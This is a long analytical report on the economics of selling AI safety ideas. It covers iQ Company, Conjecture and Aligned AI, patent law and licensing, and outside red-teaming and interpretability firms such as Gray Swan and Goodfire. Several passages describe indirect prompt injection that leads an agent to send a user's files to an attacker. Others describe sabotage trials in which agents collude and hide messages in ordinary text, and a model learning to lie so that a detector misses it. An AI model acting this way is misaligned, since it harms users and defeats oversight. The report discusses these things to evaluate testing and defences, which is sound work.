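Kaplan's practical evidence is PredictWallStreet, a business that collected stock forecasts from ordinary investors and combined them. According to iQ Company, it powered more than $2 billion in stock trades and contributed to a hedge fund's top-ten performance in 2018, before another company acquired it in 2020. Kaplan says it took 14 years to build a system that could beat the best professionals. The podcast's introduction goes further than the company's own account: PredictWallStreet is said to have outperformed Nasdaq and TD Ameritrade, both of which iQ Company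 lists as clients.

If the account is accurate, it describes a real achievement in a very competitive field, but it is weaker evidence for safe superintelligence. The forecasts came from people, and market results soon showed who was right, so the company could learn whose opinions to trust. A network that has to decide whether a plan is ethical gets no such regular, clear feedback. The investors also had no reason to hide what they were doing from the system that combined their forecasts.

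### Looking for a working system

Kaplan wrote in July 2024 that safe superintelligence was possible "today" with existing models, and that iQ Company had finished working out the implementation. A small demonstration should therefore cost far less than a new frontier model. The company's *Research* page lists papers, patents and a book, but no running version of the safe design and no benchmark result for it. Its *AGI & SuperIntelligence Presentations* page lists conference talks that explain the approach, but none of the talk descriptions mentions a demonstration. The idea may still be good, but this record makes it hard to believe that the design was ready to use in 2024.

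The nearest thing to outside review is Kaplan's paper *Designing Safe SuperIntelligence*, which Springer published with the AGI-2025 conference. Specialists now have a formal publication to criticise, in addition to the company's own white papers. Acceptance at the conference suggests that reviewers thought the argument worth discussing, but it can't establish that the network would be safe, because that would require somebody to build one and attack it.

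Kaplan says his approach would reach superintelligence sooner and could give its owner a two- or three-year lead. But if the network proved as capable as he hopes and its safeguards failed, the buyer would have a dangerous system earlier.

### Conjecture and Aligned AI

Conjecture, an alignment startup, tried to solve the problem that Kaplan leaves unsolved within each agent. Singh describes its proposed architecture, Cognitive Emulation, as a way to limit what an AI system can do and make it reason in ways that people can understand and control. A system that solves a problem through the steps a human expert might take is easier to check than one that goes straight to an answer. Its owners could also predict more confidently what it cannot do.

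The difficulty is commercial as well as technical. Conjecture's co-founder Connor Leahy discussed the proposal, also known as CoEm, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, including whether anyone could build an AI as intelligent as a human but no smarter. Even if Conjecture could build one, a frontier developer that adopted it would have to give up some of the capability it sells. Kaplan instead promises a system that is both safer and more powerful, which is easier to pitch but leaves him with more to prove.

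Leahy previously led EleutherAI, a volunteer group that worked in the open, but Conjecture keeps its code closed. This protects ideas the company might want to sell, but it also gives outsiders less to check. In October 2026, Singh still called Conjecture a research startup and wrote that it had "investigated" the architecture, which is far from having a finished product with customers.

Aligned AI, an Oxford company that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman co-founded, offered a core method, concept extrapolation, instead of a whole system. The method deals with goals that a system learns wrongly because its training examples were ambiguous. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin that always sits at the right-hand end of the level. The agent may learn to run right and then ignore the coin when the designers move it. Aligned AI's approach is to work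 out several goals that fit the training examples, such as "run right" and "get the coin", and choose between them before the difference causes harm.

Aligned AI's researchers reported in 2023 that their agent could handle the moved coin without new information about rewards. This is a narrow result in a simple game, and a frontier model faces ambiguities that nobody has listed in advance. But a buyer can repeat the test, which has a known failure and a score before and after the change. A developer could also try the method on one model without rebuilding everything around it. No frontier developer has publicly confirmed buying Aligned AI's method or Conjecture's architecture.

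### What a developer would need to see

A developer that rebuilt its systems around an outsider's design would take much longer to reverse the change than to switch off a monitor that didn't work, so it would need better evidence before starting. The seller would first have to specify the design precisely enough for another team to build it, and say in advance what results would count as failure.

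The developer could then build a small version from models it already has. It would compare its best single model, the best of several attempts by that model, an ordinary team of agents, and the full design, using the same tasks and computing budget for each. If the ordinary team did just as well as the full design, the symbolic layer would have added nothing to performance. The layer might still be worth having for safety, but the developer would know that it carried an alignment tax.

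To measure safety, testers could secretly instruct one agent in a hundred to sabotage the work. They would record how often the network stopped the sabotage before it did damage, and how often it blocked honest agents. In harder rounds, the saboteurs would know the rules, cooperate and hide messages in ordinary text. The testers should also compare checkers built on the same model as the saboteurs with checkers built on a different one. This would show how much the network depends on the diversity Kaplan counts on.

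Good results in a small trial would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a network completes 300 independent runs without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and they would have to resemble real use. A million agents may also behave differently from a hundred, and a more capable model may be better at hiding what it is doing, so the developer would have to repeat the trials as the network grew or its models became more capable.

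Testing can't cover every case, so the developer would also need an argument for why the design should work in untested ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* outlines how developers could combine monitoring, interpretability and safer design into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for iQ Company's design would have to explain why agents couldn't cooperate in secret, and people with no stake in the sale should try to find flaws in that explanation.

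A cautious developer could start by adding the shared record and approval rules to agents it already runs, without changing the models. If the record and rules caught sabotage that the developer's existing monitoring missed, Kaplan would have results to show the next buyer.

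## Patents, licences and the difficulty of selling an idea

A developer can run trials like these only if it knows the design in detail, and by then it has most of what the seller hoped to charge for. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this disclosure paradox in 1962.

### Why ideas are hard to sell

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Suppose a startup discovers that changing the order of the training data makes a model much less likely to deceive its users. The startup can explain the whole discovery in two sentences, and once it does, a developer's engineers can start trying the idea that afternoon.

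Selling to one developer also makes it harder to sell to the next. Arrow noted that without legal protection, any single buyer can end the seller's monopoly, because copying information costs almost nothing. The seller could use the idea instead of selling it, but others may be better placed to do so. A safety startup with a method for training frontier models is certainly in this position, since it can't afford to train one.

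Arrow expected buyers who can't judge an idea to pay what similar ideas have usually been worth in their experience. A developer that has read forty proposals for safe AI and used none will offer very little for the next one, even if it works.

Sharing information costs very little, so ideally anyone who could use it would get it free, but then nobody would earn anything by discovering it. Charging a price rewards the inventor but stops some people from using the invention. With most inventions, those people miss out on a benefit, such as a cheaper way to make steel. But a developer that goes without a safeguard may release its model anyway, and people who had no part in the negotiation bear the risk.

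### Secrecy, staged disclosure and paid work

The simplest remedy is a confidentiality agreement, in which the developer promises not to use or pass on what it learns. The promise is hard to enforce. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) explains that a third party such as a court may be unable to verify where an idea came from, especially if the buyer could plausibly have developed it alone. Frontier developers employ many safety researchers, so they could often truthfully say that they could have done so. Their lawyers may also refuse to sign, in case the startup later claims ownership of work the developer had already begun. Some sellers have to waive their rights before a buyer will listen to their idea.

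A seller can also reveal part of an idea for free and charge for the rest. In Anton and Yao's analysis, the free part is evidence of what the seller is withholding, provided that the seller also stands to lose money if the project fails. Suppose a startup publishes a detector that catches 60% of a model's false reports and says it has an unpublished version that catches 95%. The developer offers to pay $5 million if the better version works, but the startup must pay $500,000 if it doesn't, so a startup that was bluffing would lose money by accepting.

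This remedy favours sellers who already have money, because a seller with less to put at risk has to reveal more of the idea to be believed. An inventor who spends everything on perfecting the idea may have nothing left to put at risk, so Anton and Yao suggest going to market earlier or finding a venture capitalist first.

*Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) analyses the sale of ideas that a patent can only partly protect. In its model, the seller earns more by selling the protected part first and the unprotected part later than by selling both together. The first sale raises money that the seller can stake in the second. Buyers also pay extra for the protected part because owning it puts them in a stronger position to use the rest. A startup might first sell rights to a patented detector, then its unpatented knowledge of how to tune the detector for a new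 AI model.

A startup can also sell its staff's labour instead of the idea. The developer hires them at an agreed rate and learns what the idea is worth as the work goes on. Arrow describes a similar arrangement in military buying, the cost-plus contract, in which the government pays a supplier's costs plus a fee because nobody can predict the costs. The buyer takes on a risk that the supplier couldn't bear, but the supplier has less reason to be efficient.

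A safety startup paid this way earns the same whether its idea prevents a disaster or does nothing. It can also lose future work by teaching the developer's staff to continue without it. Arrow observed that people take what they know with them when they change employers, so a developer that hires one of the inventors may not need to hire the startup.

### Paying an inventor to keep quiet

*Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) found that an inventor with no patent and no money can still expect a sizable share of the invention's market value.

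Anton and Yao's model has one inventor and two competing firms. The inventor explains the whole idea to one firm for free. That firm now knows the idea is good and could use it without paying, but the inventor could still tell its rival. The firm will earn more if the rival never finds out, so it pays the inventor to keep quiet. Anton and Yao later called this the "blackmail model".

The firm promises the inventor a share of the profit it makes as the idea's only user. If the inventor tells the rival, that profit disappears and so does the inventor's share. A seller with a worthless idea gets nothing, because the idea produces no profit to share.

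An idea adds M to a firm's profit if the firm is its only user, and D to each firm's profit if a rival has it too. Anton and Yao explain that the firm has to pay the inventor at least roughly D, because otherwise the inventor and the rival could make a deal that suited them both. The firm won't pay more than M − D, which is what it would lose if the rival got the idea. A deal is therefore possible only when M is at least twice D, which means that the two firms together would earn no more from the idea than one firm would earn alone.

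The invented figures below apply this to two developers, Alder and Birch. Alder hears each idea first.

| Method | Alder's extra profit as sole user (M) | Each developer's extra profit if both have it (D) | Most Alder would pay for silence (M − D) | Public harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper way to train models | $90 million | $25 million | $65 million | None |
| Weapons safeguard that attracts cautious customers | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million | $500 million |
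| Weapons safeguard that cuts legal costs | $3 million | $3 million | Nothing | $500 million |

The cheaper training method is valuable to Alder mainly because Birch doesn't have it. If both developers had it, competition would make them pass most of the saving on to customers. The inventor can expect at least $25 million, and possibly much more.

The safeguard that attracts cautious customers prevents $500 million of harm, but its inventor gets $1 million to $2 million, at most 0.4% of the benefit. Alder has no commercial reason to pay for sparing people outside the company an attack, because doing so doesn't raise its profit.

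The inventor of the safeguard that cuts legal costs can't threaten Alder by offering to reveal it to Birch, because Alder saves $3 million whether or not Birch uses it too. Alder might even be glad to see the idea leak if a disaster at Birch would bring strict new rules for the whole industry. The threat works only for ideas that a developer wants to keep from its rivals, and a responsible developer might want its rivals to have good safeguards.

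Several of the model's assumptions may also fail for AI developers. One is that Alder and the inventor can see how much profit the idea brings, so that they can write a contract about it. But a developer changes many things between one AI model and the next, and would struggle to work out how much profit came from a single safety technique.

The inventor must also be free to talk to Birch. If Alder insists on a confidentiality agreement that binds both sides, the inventor gains some protection against theft but can no longer threaten to take the idea to Birch. Publishing the idea also removes that threat. iQ Company has put the outline of its design online, so it can offer a buyer little secrecy.

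A promise not to tell other developers may not be believable either. Someone who founded a company to prevent a catastrophe has a strong reason to tell every developer how to prevent it, however much Alder pays. If the founder does keep the promise, everyone who uses or is affected by Birch's models goes without the protection.

The number of developers matters too. Alder has at least four rivals, so it would have to trust the inventor not to approach any of them, and hope that none of the rivals' researchers had the same idea. But the inventor also has more developers to approach if Alder offers too little.

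Finally, the model concerns inventions that are easy to copy, but many safety methods need months of adaptation before they work on a particular AI model. Alder then gains less by stealing the idea and has less reason to worry about Birch hearing of it. But the inventor may be able to charge for the adaptation.

### What a patent would add

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even if they thought of it independently, usually for up to twenty years from filing. In principle this solves the disclosure paradox, because the inventor can explain the method to every developer and still charge them all. In return, the inventor has to describe the method publicly. Patent offices generally publish an application eighteen months after the first filing, and may still refuse the patent after that.

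Arrow doubted that the law could ever protect information completely. He gave the example of elaborate tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. If another inventor reads the results and tests related metals, that inventor has used the discovery, but making them pay for it would take an unimaginably complex law. Similarly, a patent on one way of spotting deception inside a model might encourage other researchers to find a different way that the patent doesn't cover.

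When legal protection is weak, inventors may prefer to keep their best ideas secret. In the model in *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004), inventors protect large inventions mainly through secrecy. That would be bad for safety, since the owner of the most valuable safeguard would have the most reason to hide it.

An international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) secures a filing date in more than 150 countries, but it isn't a patent. To get one, the applicant has to apply separately to each national or regional office where it wants protection, in most cases within thirty months of its earliest filing. Each application costs money and may be refused. A small company usually has to choose a few countries, and its patents have no force elsewhere.

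In the United States, the method must also be more than an abstract idea. In Alice v. CLS Bank (2014), the Supreme Court threw out patents on using a computer as a trusted middleman in financial trades. The court decided that the patents claimed an abstract idea and that having an ordinary computer carry it out added nothing inventive.

The federal appeals court that hears patent cases applied this reasoning to AI in Recentive v. Fox (2025). Recentive had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television programmes. The court ruled that nobody can get a patent just for applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data. It left open the possibility of patenting improvements to machine learning.

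The US Patent and Trademark Office has since become more welcoming. In Ex parte Desjardins (2025), a panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, withdrew an abstract-idea objection to an application from Google DeepMind. The application described how to train a model on new tasks without making it worse at old ones, and the panel saw this as an improvement to the model itself. A separate objection, that the method was obvious, remained.

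Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) predicts one of the best years for American software patents in more than a decade. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Patent Outlook for 2026* (2026) is also optimistic but notes that the patent office can't change the law. Both come from law firms, which earn money from patent work. A patent granted under the office's friendlier policy may still fail in court, and a developer negotiating a licence will offer less because of that risk.

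These decisions give a safety startup some idea of which designs it could patent. A training technique that stops a model from losing its safeguards when it learns new tasks looks fairly similar to the one in DeepMind's application. A plan for ordinary models to discuss a decision and then vote looks more like an old idea carried out with standard tools. Parts of iQ Company's design could face that objection, depending on how its lawyers word the claims.

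Even a valid patent is hard to enforce if the owner can't tell who is using the method. The owner can't check for a patented training method the way a carmaker can check for a patented part, by buying a competitor's car and taking it apart. If the model is closed, the owner can only send it questions, and two quite different methods might produce the same answers. A court can order a developer to hand over records, but the owner needs a good reason to suspect infringement before suing. Papers and system cards might provide that reason, so a developer that explains its safeguards in detail is easier to sue than one that keeps them secret. This gives developers a reason to publish less.

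### iQ Company's applications

None of iQ Company's AI patent applications appears to have been granted, though one could have been since the company last updated its list.

At least seven of the entries on iQ Company's patent list have numbers beginning with 63, which the US patent office assigns to provisional applications. The office never examines provisional applications, and an inventor has to file a full or international application within twelve months to keep the early filing date. The thirty-month deadline for national applications in most countries has now passed for any iQ Company invention first filed before April 2024. The list doesn't show where the company has applied since.

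The title of one iQ Company application mentions scenarios with technology from fourteen named companies and platforms, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. This suggests which companies iQ Company has in mind, but naming them in a title gives it no rights over anything they do.

Readers can easily mistake these filings for patents. Coin Insider's *New Patent for Personalised SuperIntelligence (PSI) Ensures Safer AI Development* is about one of them, and only the text below the headline makes clear that it is an application. The headline is also wrong about safety, because patent examiners consider whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious, and don't test whether it makes AI safer.

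### Choosing who gets the safeguard

A patent owner can give one developer an exclusive licence or sell non-exclusive licences to several. In the Alder and Birch example, an exclusive licence for the cheaper training method is worth up to $90 million, whereas two non-exclusive licences would bring in at most $50 million. For the safeguard that cuts legal costs, an exclusive licence is worth only $3 million and two non-exclusive licences $6 million. If the safeguard saved five developers $3 million each, the inventor could earn the most, up to $15 million, by licensing it to all five, which would also protect the most people.

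The safeguard that attracts cautious customers is more awkward, because Alder would pay up to $3 million to have it alone, but the two developers together would pay only $2 million to share it. Many safety startups tell developers that safety will give them an advantage over competitors. That advantage disappears once the startup has sold the same safeguard to everyone, so a startup that relies on this argument has a financial reason to withhold the safeguard from some developers. The startup could compromise by giving Alder a six-month head start, after which anyone could buy a licence.

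The parties also have to decide how to calculate the fee. A royalty, which rises with use or sales, lets a developer pay little until it knows that the method works, but it can discourage the developer from using a safeguard widely. If a startup charges a hundredth of a cent for each request its method checks, a developer that handles ten billion requests a month would pay $1 million a month to check them all and $100,000 to check a tenth of them. A fixed annual fee removes this incentive to check fewer requests, but the developer has to commit money before it knows how useful the method will be.

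There is no well-known public case of a frontier developer paying a royalty for a safety design, though such a deal could exist under a confidentiality agreement. A startup that plans to rely on royalties for its income therefore can't point to an established market, and a developer's managers have no earlier price to compare with the startup's asking price.

### Sharing patents through the Shared AI License Foundation

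In a patent pool, several owners combine their patents and offer them under a single licence. The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk trace the practice to sewing machines in the mid-19th century and mention video compression as a modern example. A pool could help spread safeguards because a developer would need only one contract. However, pools usually form around a technology that a whole industry has to use, and developers haven't agreed on any such standard for safe AI.

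Some developers have started sharing patents on AI models more generally. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026) announced its formation in April 2026, with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech as founders. Each member lets the others use its patents in foundation models, which are general models that companies build other products on. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes the licence as worldwide, royalty-free and non-exclusive. Members can't pass it on, and they pay $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies.

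CMS and Marks & Clerk call the foundation's arrangement a patent pool. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, says it isn't one because members pay no royalties. A startup could earn money by putting a patent into a traditional pool, but not by joining the foundation.

The arrangement covers software for building and training models, but not hardware, user applications or versions of models for particular fields. It would probably cover a patented training method, but might not cover a monitor that a business adds to its own AI agents. OpenAI, Google and xAI were not members in April, so a safeguard shared this way would not have reached those frontier developers. The foundation was still seeking members in late May, according to Scherer's *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (2026).

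The Shared AI License Foundation involves fewer patents than the headline figure implies. Scherer reports that its members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI, but the foundation says only that they have filed or acquired over 33,000 patent families since 2019, without limiting the figure to AI. Scherer's data suggest that about 4.3% of IBM's portfolio and 3% of Microsoft's would qualify for sharing. IBM would contribute about 60% of the qualifying patents, and Anthropic 0.3%.

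A safety startup that joined would have to let Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, some of the customers it most wants, use its qualifying patents without paying royalties. In return, the other members couldn't sue it over their qualifying patents, but that protection may be worth little to a company that doesn't build models.

The foundation could also reduce the price of a safety patent that the startup sells outright. If Anthropic bought a qualifying patent, Meta and Microsoft could use it for free. That would spread the safeguard but give Anthropic less reason to buy the patent. Anthropic could avoid this by licensing the patent from the startup instead of buying it.

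A startup that stays outside the foundation can still demand payment from its members. It may be poorly received, because the foundation's founders are worried about companies that buy patents to sue. A startup with an original safety design has a better moral claim than such a company, but if it makes no product and earns its income from licences, a developer's lawyers may treat it much the same.

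The foundation was modelled on the Open Invention Network, which protects open-source software and has more than 4,000 members. Individuals and small businesses can join the network free, and Google helps to fund it. A similar offer for safety patents could cover many more developers, but someone other than the inventors' customers would have to pay the inventors.

### Free designs and conditional licences

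iQ Company's combination of free designs and paid advice is probably the best way to spread an idea, since a developer can try it without negotiating. It is a less reliable way to earn money, because the developers with the most capable researchers have the least need for advice. The pending patents could also make a careful developer hesitate. Before building on a free design, its lawyers would want written permission that covers any patent the company later obtains.

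Vendrov and Kozak propose, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that researchers should release their work for free but attach safety conditions. They take the idea from the GNU General Public License (GPL), which many programmers use to share their code. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code has to release the whole program on the same terms, so the condition passes to each later program that uses the code.

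A safety licence would pass on a different condition, such as an audit by an AI safety organisation, to any work built on the licensed code or models. AI researchers build heavily on one another's code and models, so if enough of them adopted the licence, the first system to match human abilities might have to comply. Vendrov and Kozak want the licence to include both broad principles and specific rules that a court can enforce. They also consider requiring users to follow its latest version, because many important safety measures haven't been invented yet, but they admit this could put users off.

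One proposal is for a committee of safety and policy experts to judge licence violations, perhaps with an automated test. Inventors could sue violators, and if a violation were very serious, the research community could stop publishing work that builds on the licensed code. An automated test would cost little, but developers could learn to pass it without making their systems safer.

A commenter on the post objects that large technology companies avoid GPL code and write their own replacements, which they can easily afford. Vendrov replies that the GPL threatens a company's ability to keep its software private, while most of the proposed safety conditions would only add some cost. He accepts that companies may fear a clause that lets someone else change their obligations later. Another commenter doubts that anyone could turn broad principles into rules clear enough for a lawyer to apply.

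The objection that developers could write their own replacements is serious, because these licences rely mainly on copyright, which protects code but not the method behind it. A developer could read the paper and have its engineers write a new version. The GPL's main conditions also apply only when someone distributes a program. Frontier developers often keep their models on their own servers and sell access, so a safety licence would have to cover private use too.

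An inventor with a patent could prevent developers from escaping licence conditions by rewriting the code. The inventor could license the method free to developers that accept the conditions and sue those that use it without accepting them. This would spread both the method and the conditions but bring in no fees, and the inventor would still need money for lawyers and a way to discover which closed models use the method.

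## What frontier developers pay outside firms for

Outside testing has an established market, but licensing safety ideas does not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, according to The Information. Gray Swan tests how easily an attacker can trick a model into misbehaving, and its work appears in recent system cards from two of those developers.

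### One evaluation, step by step

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email or web page. If the agent follows the instruction, it might send the attacker the user's private files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Gray Swan's test of how often such attacks work on OpenAI's flagship model. The contract isn't public, so parts of the following account are inferred from what the two companies would have had to settle.

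The first step would be to decide which attacks to try, on which version of the model, how many times, and what counts as a success. For example, an attack that gets an agent to draft a harmful email but not send it could count as a success or a failure. Another decision is whether to leave the safeguards on. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards, which is closer to what customers use. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used Gray Swan's attacks on the model without extra safeguards, which is a better test of the model itself.

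The scope should also state which outside systems the model can reach. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular left test systems connected to the live internet in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

The two sides also have to agree on secrecy terms. The developer doesn't want its release plans or its model's weaknesses to leak. The tester wants to keep the attacks it discovers, because it can use them again on other models, and it may want to publish its findings. A reasonable compromise would give the developer a few weeks to fix the worst flaws and then let the tester publish.

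The tester then needs access to the model. Red-teamers can do a lot with an early account that lets them send requests and read the answers, whereas interpretability researchers need to see inside the model. Testers can also have very little time. Apollo Research had roughly three days to test Astra, according to the software company MindStudio. That may be enough to run a prepared set of attacks, but it leaves little time to invent new ones for an unfamiliar model.

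Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks that people had devised in its contests earlier in 2026. The attacks covered coding, computer use and the use of other software tools. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. In Anthropic's test, a single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 worked 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 38% (1 − 0.969^15). The lower observed rate suggests that the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, so the developer could start by fixing those.

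After testing, the developer gets a private report. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* promises transcripts that the customer can reproduce, a judgment of how serious each failure is, and the raw data from every attempt. The developer's engineers can check and dispute the results. According to *Gray Swan*, a third party's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Gray Swan and Anthropic found grading mistakes in an earlier benchmark when Gray Swan tested the model, and the published figures use the corrected grading.

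The developer can then train the model to resist the attacks, add a filter, or limit what the agent can do without permission. Repeating the same attacks afterwards is a poor test of the fix, since the model may have learned to recognise only those. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that a fixed set of known attacks can give false reassurance. To avoid this, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its own jailbreak tests from an automated attacker that it didn't use in training.

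Finally, the developer decides what to publish. OpenAI gives Gray Swan's test two short paragraphs and a chart. They include the success rates and the number of attacks, but not the fee, the length of access or the most serious individual failures.

Failure rates in different system cards aren't always comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's is 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's, although both used attacks from Gray Swan's contests and allowed 15 attempts. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's larger set also included attacks from April. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as hard to attack.

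Comparisons within one card are safer but still imperfect. Anthropic reports that the rate for its own models fell from 5.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5, and gives 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best result among other companies' models. It tested those models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. It also warns against comparing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because contestants developed some of the attacks against that model.

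### Gray Swan's business

Gray Swan grew out of AI safety research at Carnegie Mellon University. Matt Fredrikson is its chief executive and Zico Kolter its chief scientist. Kolter is also on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*.

Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026 in a round led by the investment firms Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. It will spend some of the money on selling its products more widely. In the company's announcement of the round, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) says Gray Swan has more than 20 customers, including frontier developers and other large companies. The announcement doesn't give the company's revenue or valuation, or the number of customers in each group.

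Gray Swan has three main products. Arena is a continuous contest to break AI models, with more than 15,000 competitors at the time of the announcement. Shade is an AI agent that automatically attacks models and other agents. Cygnal monitors AI systems as they run and blocks anything that violates the customer's rules, including an agent's attempts to use prohibited tools.

Arena supplies attacks for Shade and Cygnal. If a contestant hides an instruction in a calendar invitation and gets an agent to delete files, Gray Swan can put that attack in a benchmark for developers, teach Shade to try variations on it, and train Cygnal to block it. The company pays for the discovery once and can sell it in three forms. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* similarly argues that Gray Swan's work for frontier developers and its product for other businesses are the same work. Madrona owns part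 of Gray Swan, but its account of how the products fit together is plausible.

Gray Swan's founders also say that Shade is now quite a bit better than people at breaking models, according to The Indie Feed's *AI Security* (2026). If they are right, people will be most useful for finding new types of attack that Shade can then copy. But developers can also build their own automated attackers. OpenAI has one called GPT-Red, and might have little use for Shade if GPT-Red found the same flaws.

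The Astra card contains some evidence that an outsider's attacks add to a developer's own testing. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. With Gray Swan's attacks, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time. The two tests used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI would have thought Astra more resistant to attack if it had relied on GPT-Red alone.

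### Checking the claim about "every major frontier lab"

Gray Swan describes its reach differently from page to page. The headline of Link's announcement refers to "every major frontier lab", but the line below it names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Gray Swan's home page, *Your AI Systems Will Misbehave*, claims that all leading frontier labs rely on the company's technology and displays a different set of logos. The table compares these claims with other evidence for Amazon and the five frontier developers that Epoch AI counts.

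| Developer | Named in the May 2026 announcement | Logo on the home page | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Reports results from Gray Swan's benchmarks in its system cards |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Reports Gray Swan's test in the Astra system card |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Sponsored one of Gray Swan's contests |
| Meta | Yes | No | Gray Swan says a Meta system card cites it |
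| Amazon | No | Yes | None found |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | No | No | None found |

Anthropic and OpenAI confirm in their own documents that they use Gray Swan's work, and Google DeepMind and Meta probably use it too. "Every major frontier lab" would be accurate only if xAI isn't counted as a major lab. Most of Gray Swan's 20-plus customers must be other kinds of businesses, unless it works for many developers that it doesn't name.

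Link also reports that 11 recent system cards cite Gray Swan. Several of these may come from the same developer, since Anthropic publishes a card with every model. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, published after Link's announcement, includes another Gray Swan result, so the total has probably risen since May.

A citation doesn't prove that the developer is a customer either. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes Gray Swan benchmark results for Muse Spark and several OpenAI models, and neither Meta nor OpenAI had to buy anything for Anthropic to run those tests.

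Gray Swan's *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats* goes further and claims that "all model system cards" cite the company, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own count of 11. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures before Astra's release and listed Gray Swan among the outside testers for only one of them. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* accurately says that published system cards have cited its research, which is still impressive for a small company.

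### Goodfire and the inside of the model

Goodfire, a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, sells help with understanding what happens inside a model when it fails, which red-teamers usually can't show. Its earlier platform, Ember, gives users direct access to a model's "internal thoughts", according to PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI*. The company now offers what it calls a model design environment, where its staff work with the customer's to study a model, change its behaviour and monitor it in use.

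Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire's announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, lists as partners the Arc Institute (which does biological research), the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Prima Mente (which built a model of how the body switches genes on and off). Most of these partners want to learn about biology or medicine, and none is among the five frontier developers that Epoch AI counts.

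Anthropic invested in Goodfire as part of an earlier $50 million round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. But that doesn't necessarily make Anthropic a customer, and it already studies its own models' internals. A developer would also have reason to hesitate before giving Goodfire access to its model's internals, because the model is the company's most valuable secret.

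Goodfire says it halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using interpretability during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This is the company's best evidence that it can change a model. Its tools look for signs of an unwanted behaviour inside the model, and the training then targets the parts responsible.

Halving the error rate would be valuable to almost any developer, but a buyer would need to know the starting rate, because a fall from 20% to 10% is much more useful than one from 2% to 1%. The buyer should also check the refusal rate and compare the model with a version that had an equal amount of ordinary training. The size of frontier models may not rule the method out, since Goodfire later published an account of extracting internal signals from a trillion-parameter model.

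Goodfire's best-known scientific result came from studying Prima Mente's model. Goodfire says it used what the model had learned to identify a new class of biological signs of Alzheimer's disease. This suggests that Goodfire's tools can find real information inside a model. It isn't evidence that the tools can make a model safer, because Goodfire didn't need to change the model's behaviour.

Safety researchers also disagree about whether using interpretability in training weakens it as an independent check, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*. Suppose a detector flags when a model is about to lie, and training rewards the model whenever the detector doesn't flag anything. The model might become more honest or learn to lie in a way that the detector misses, and the detector's readings would look the same either way. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping a second detector out of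 training, as OpenAI does with one of its automated attackers, though a model that learns to evade one detector may also evade similar ones.

### Ways of charging

Few of these companies publish prices. The table lists the main ways they charge, mostly from Gray Swan's *Free to Start, Built to Scale*. Companies that charge by usage usually charge per token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

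| Way of charging | Example | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per engagement | Gray Swan's private red-teaming | None |
| Fee per assessment or model | Shade | Free trial, then no published fee |
| Subscription or package | Shade with unlimited testing | None |
| Charge per use | Agent Shield, a Gray Swan filter | 50 million tokens free, then no published rate |
| Charge per use | Security software from Tumeryk | $20 per million tokens above a monthly allowance of 5 million |
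| Sponsored prize contest | Arena | Prizes of up to $171,800, but no published fee for sponsors |
| Research partnership | Gray Swan's custom research, Goodfire's design partnerships | None |
| Model access or computing credits | Cathedral's use of OpenAI's models | None |

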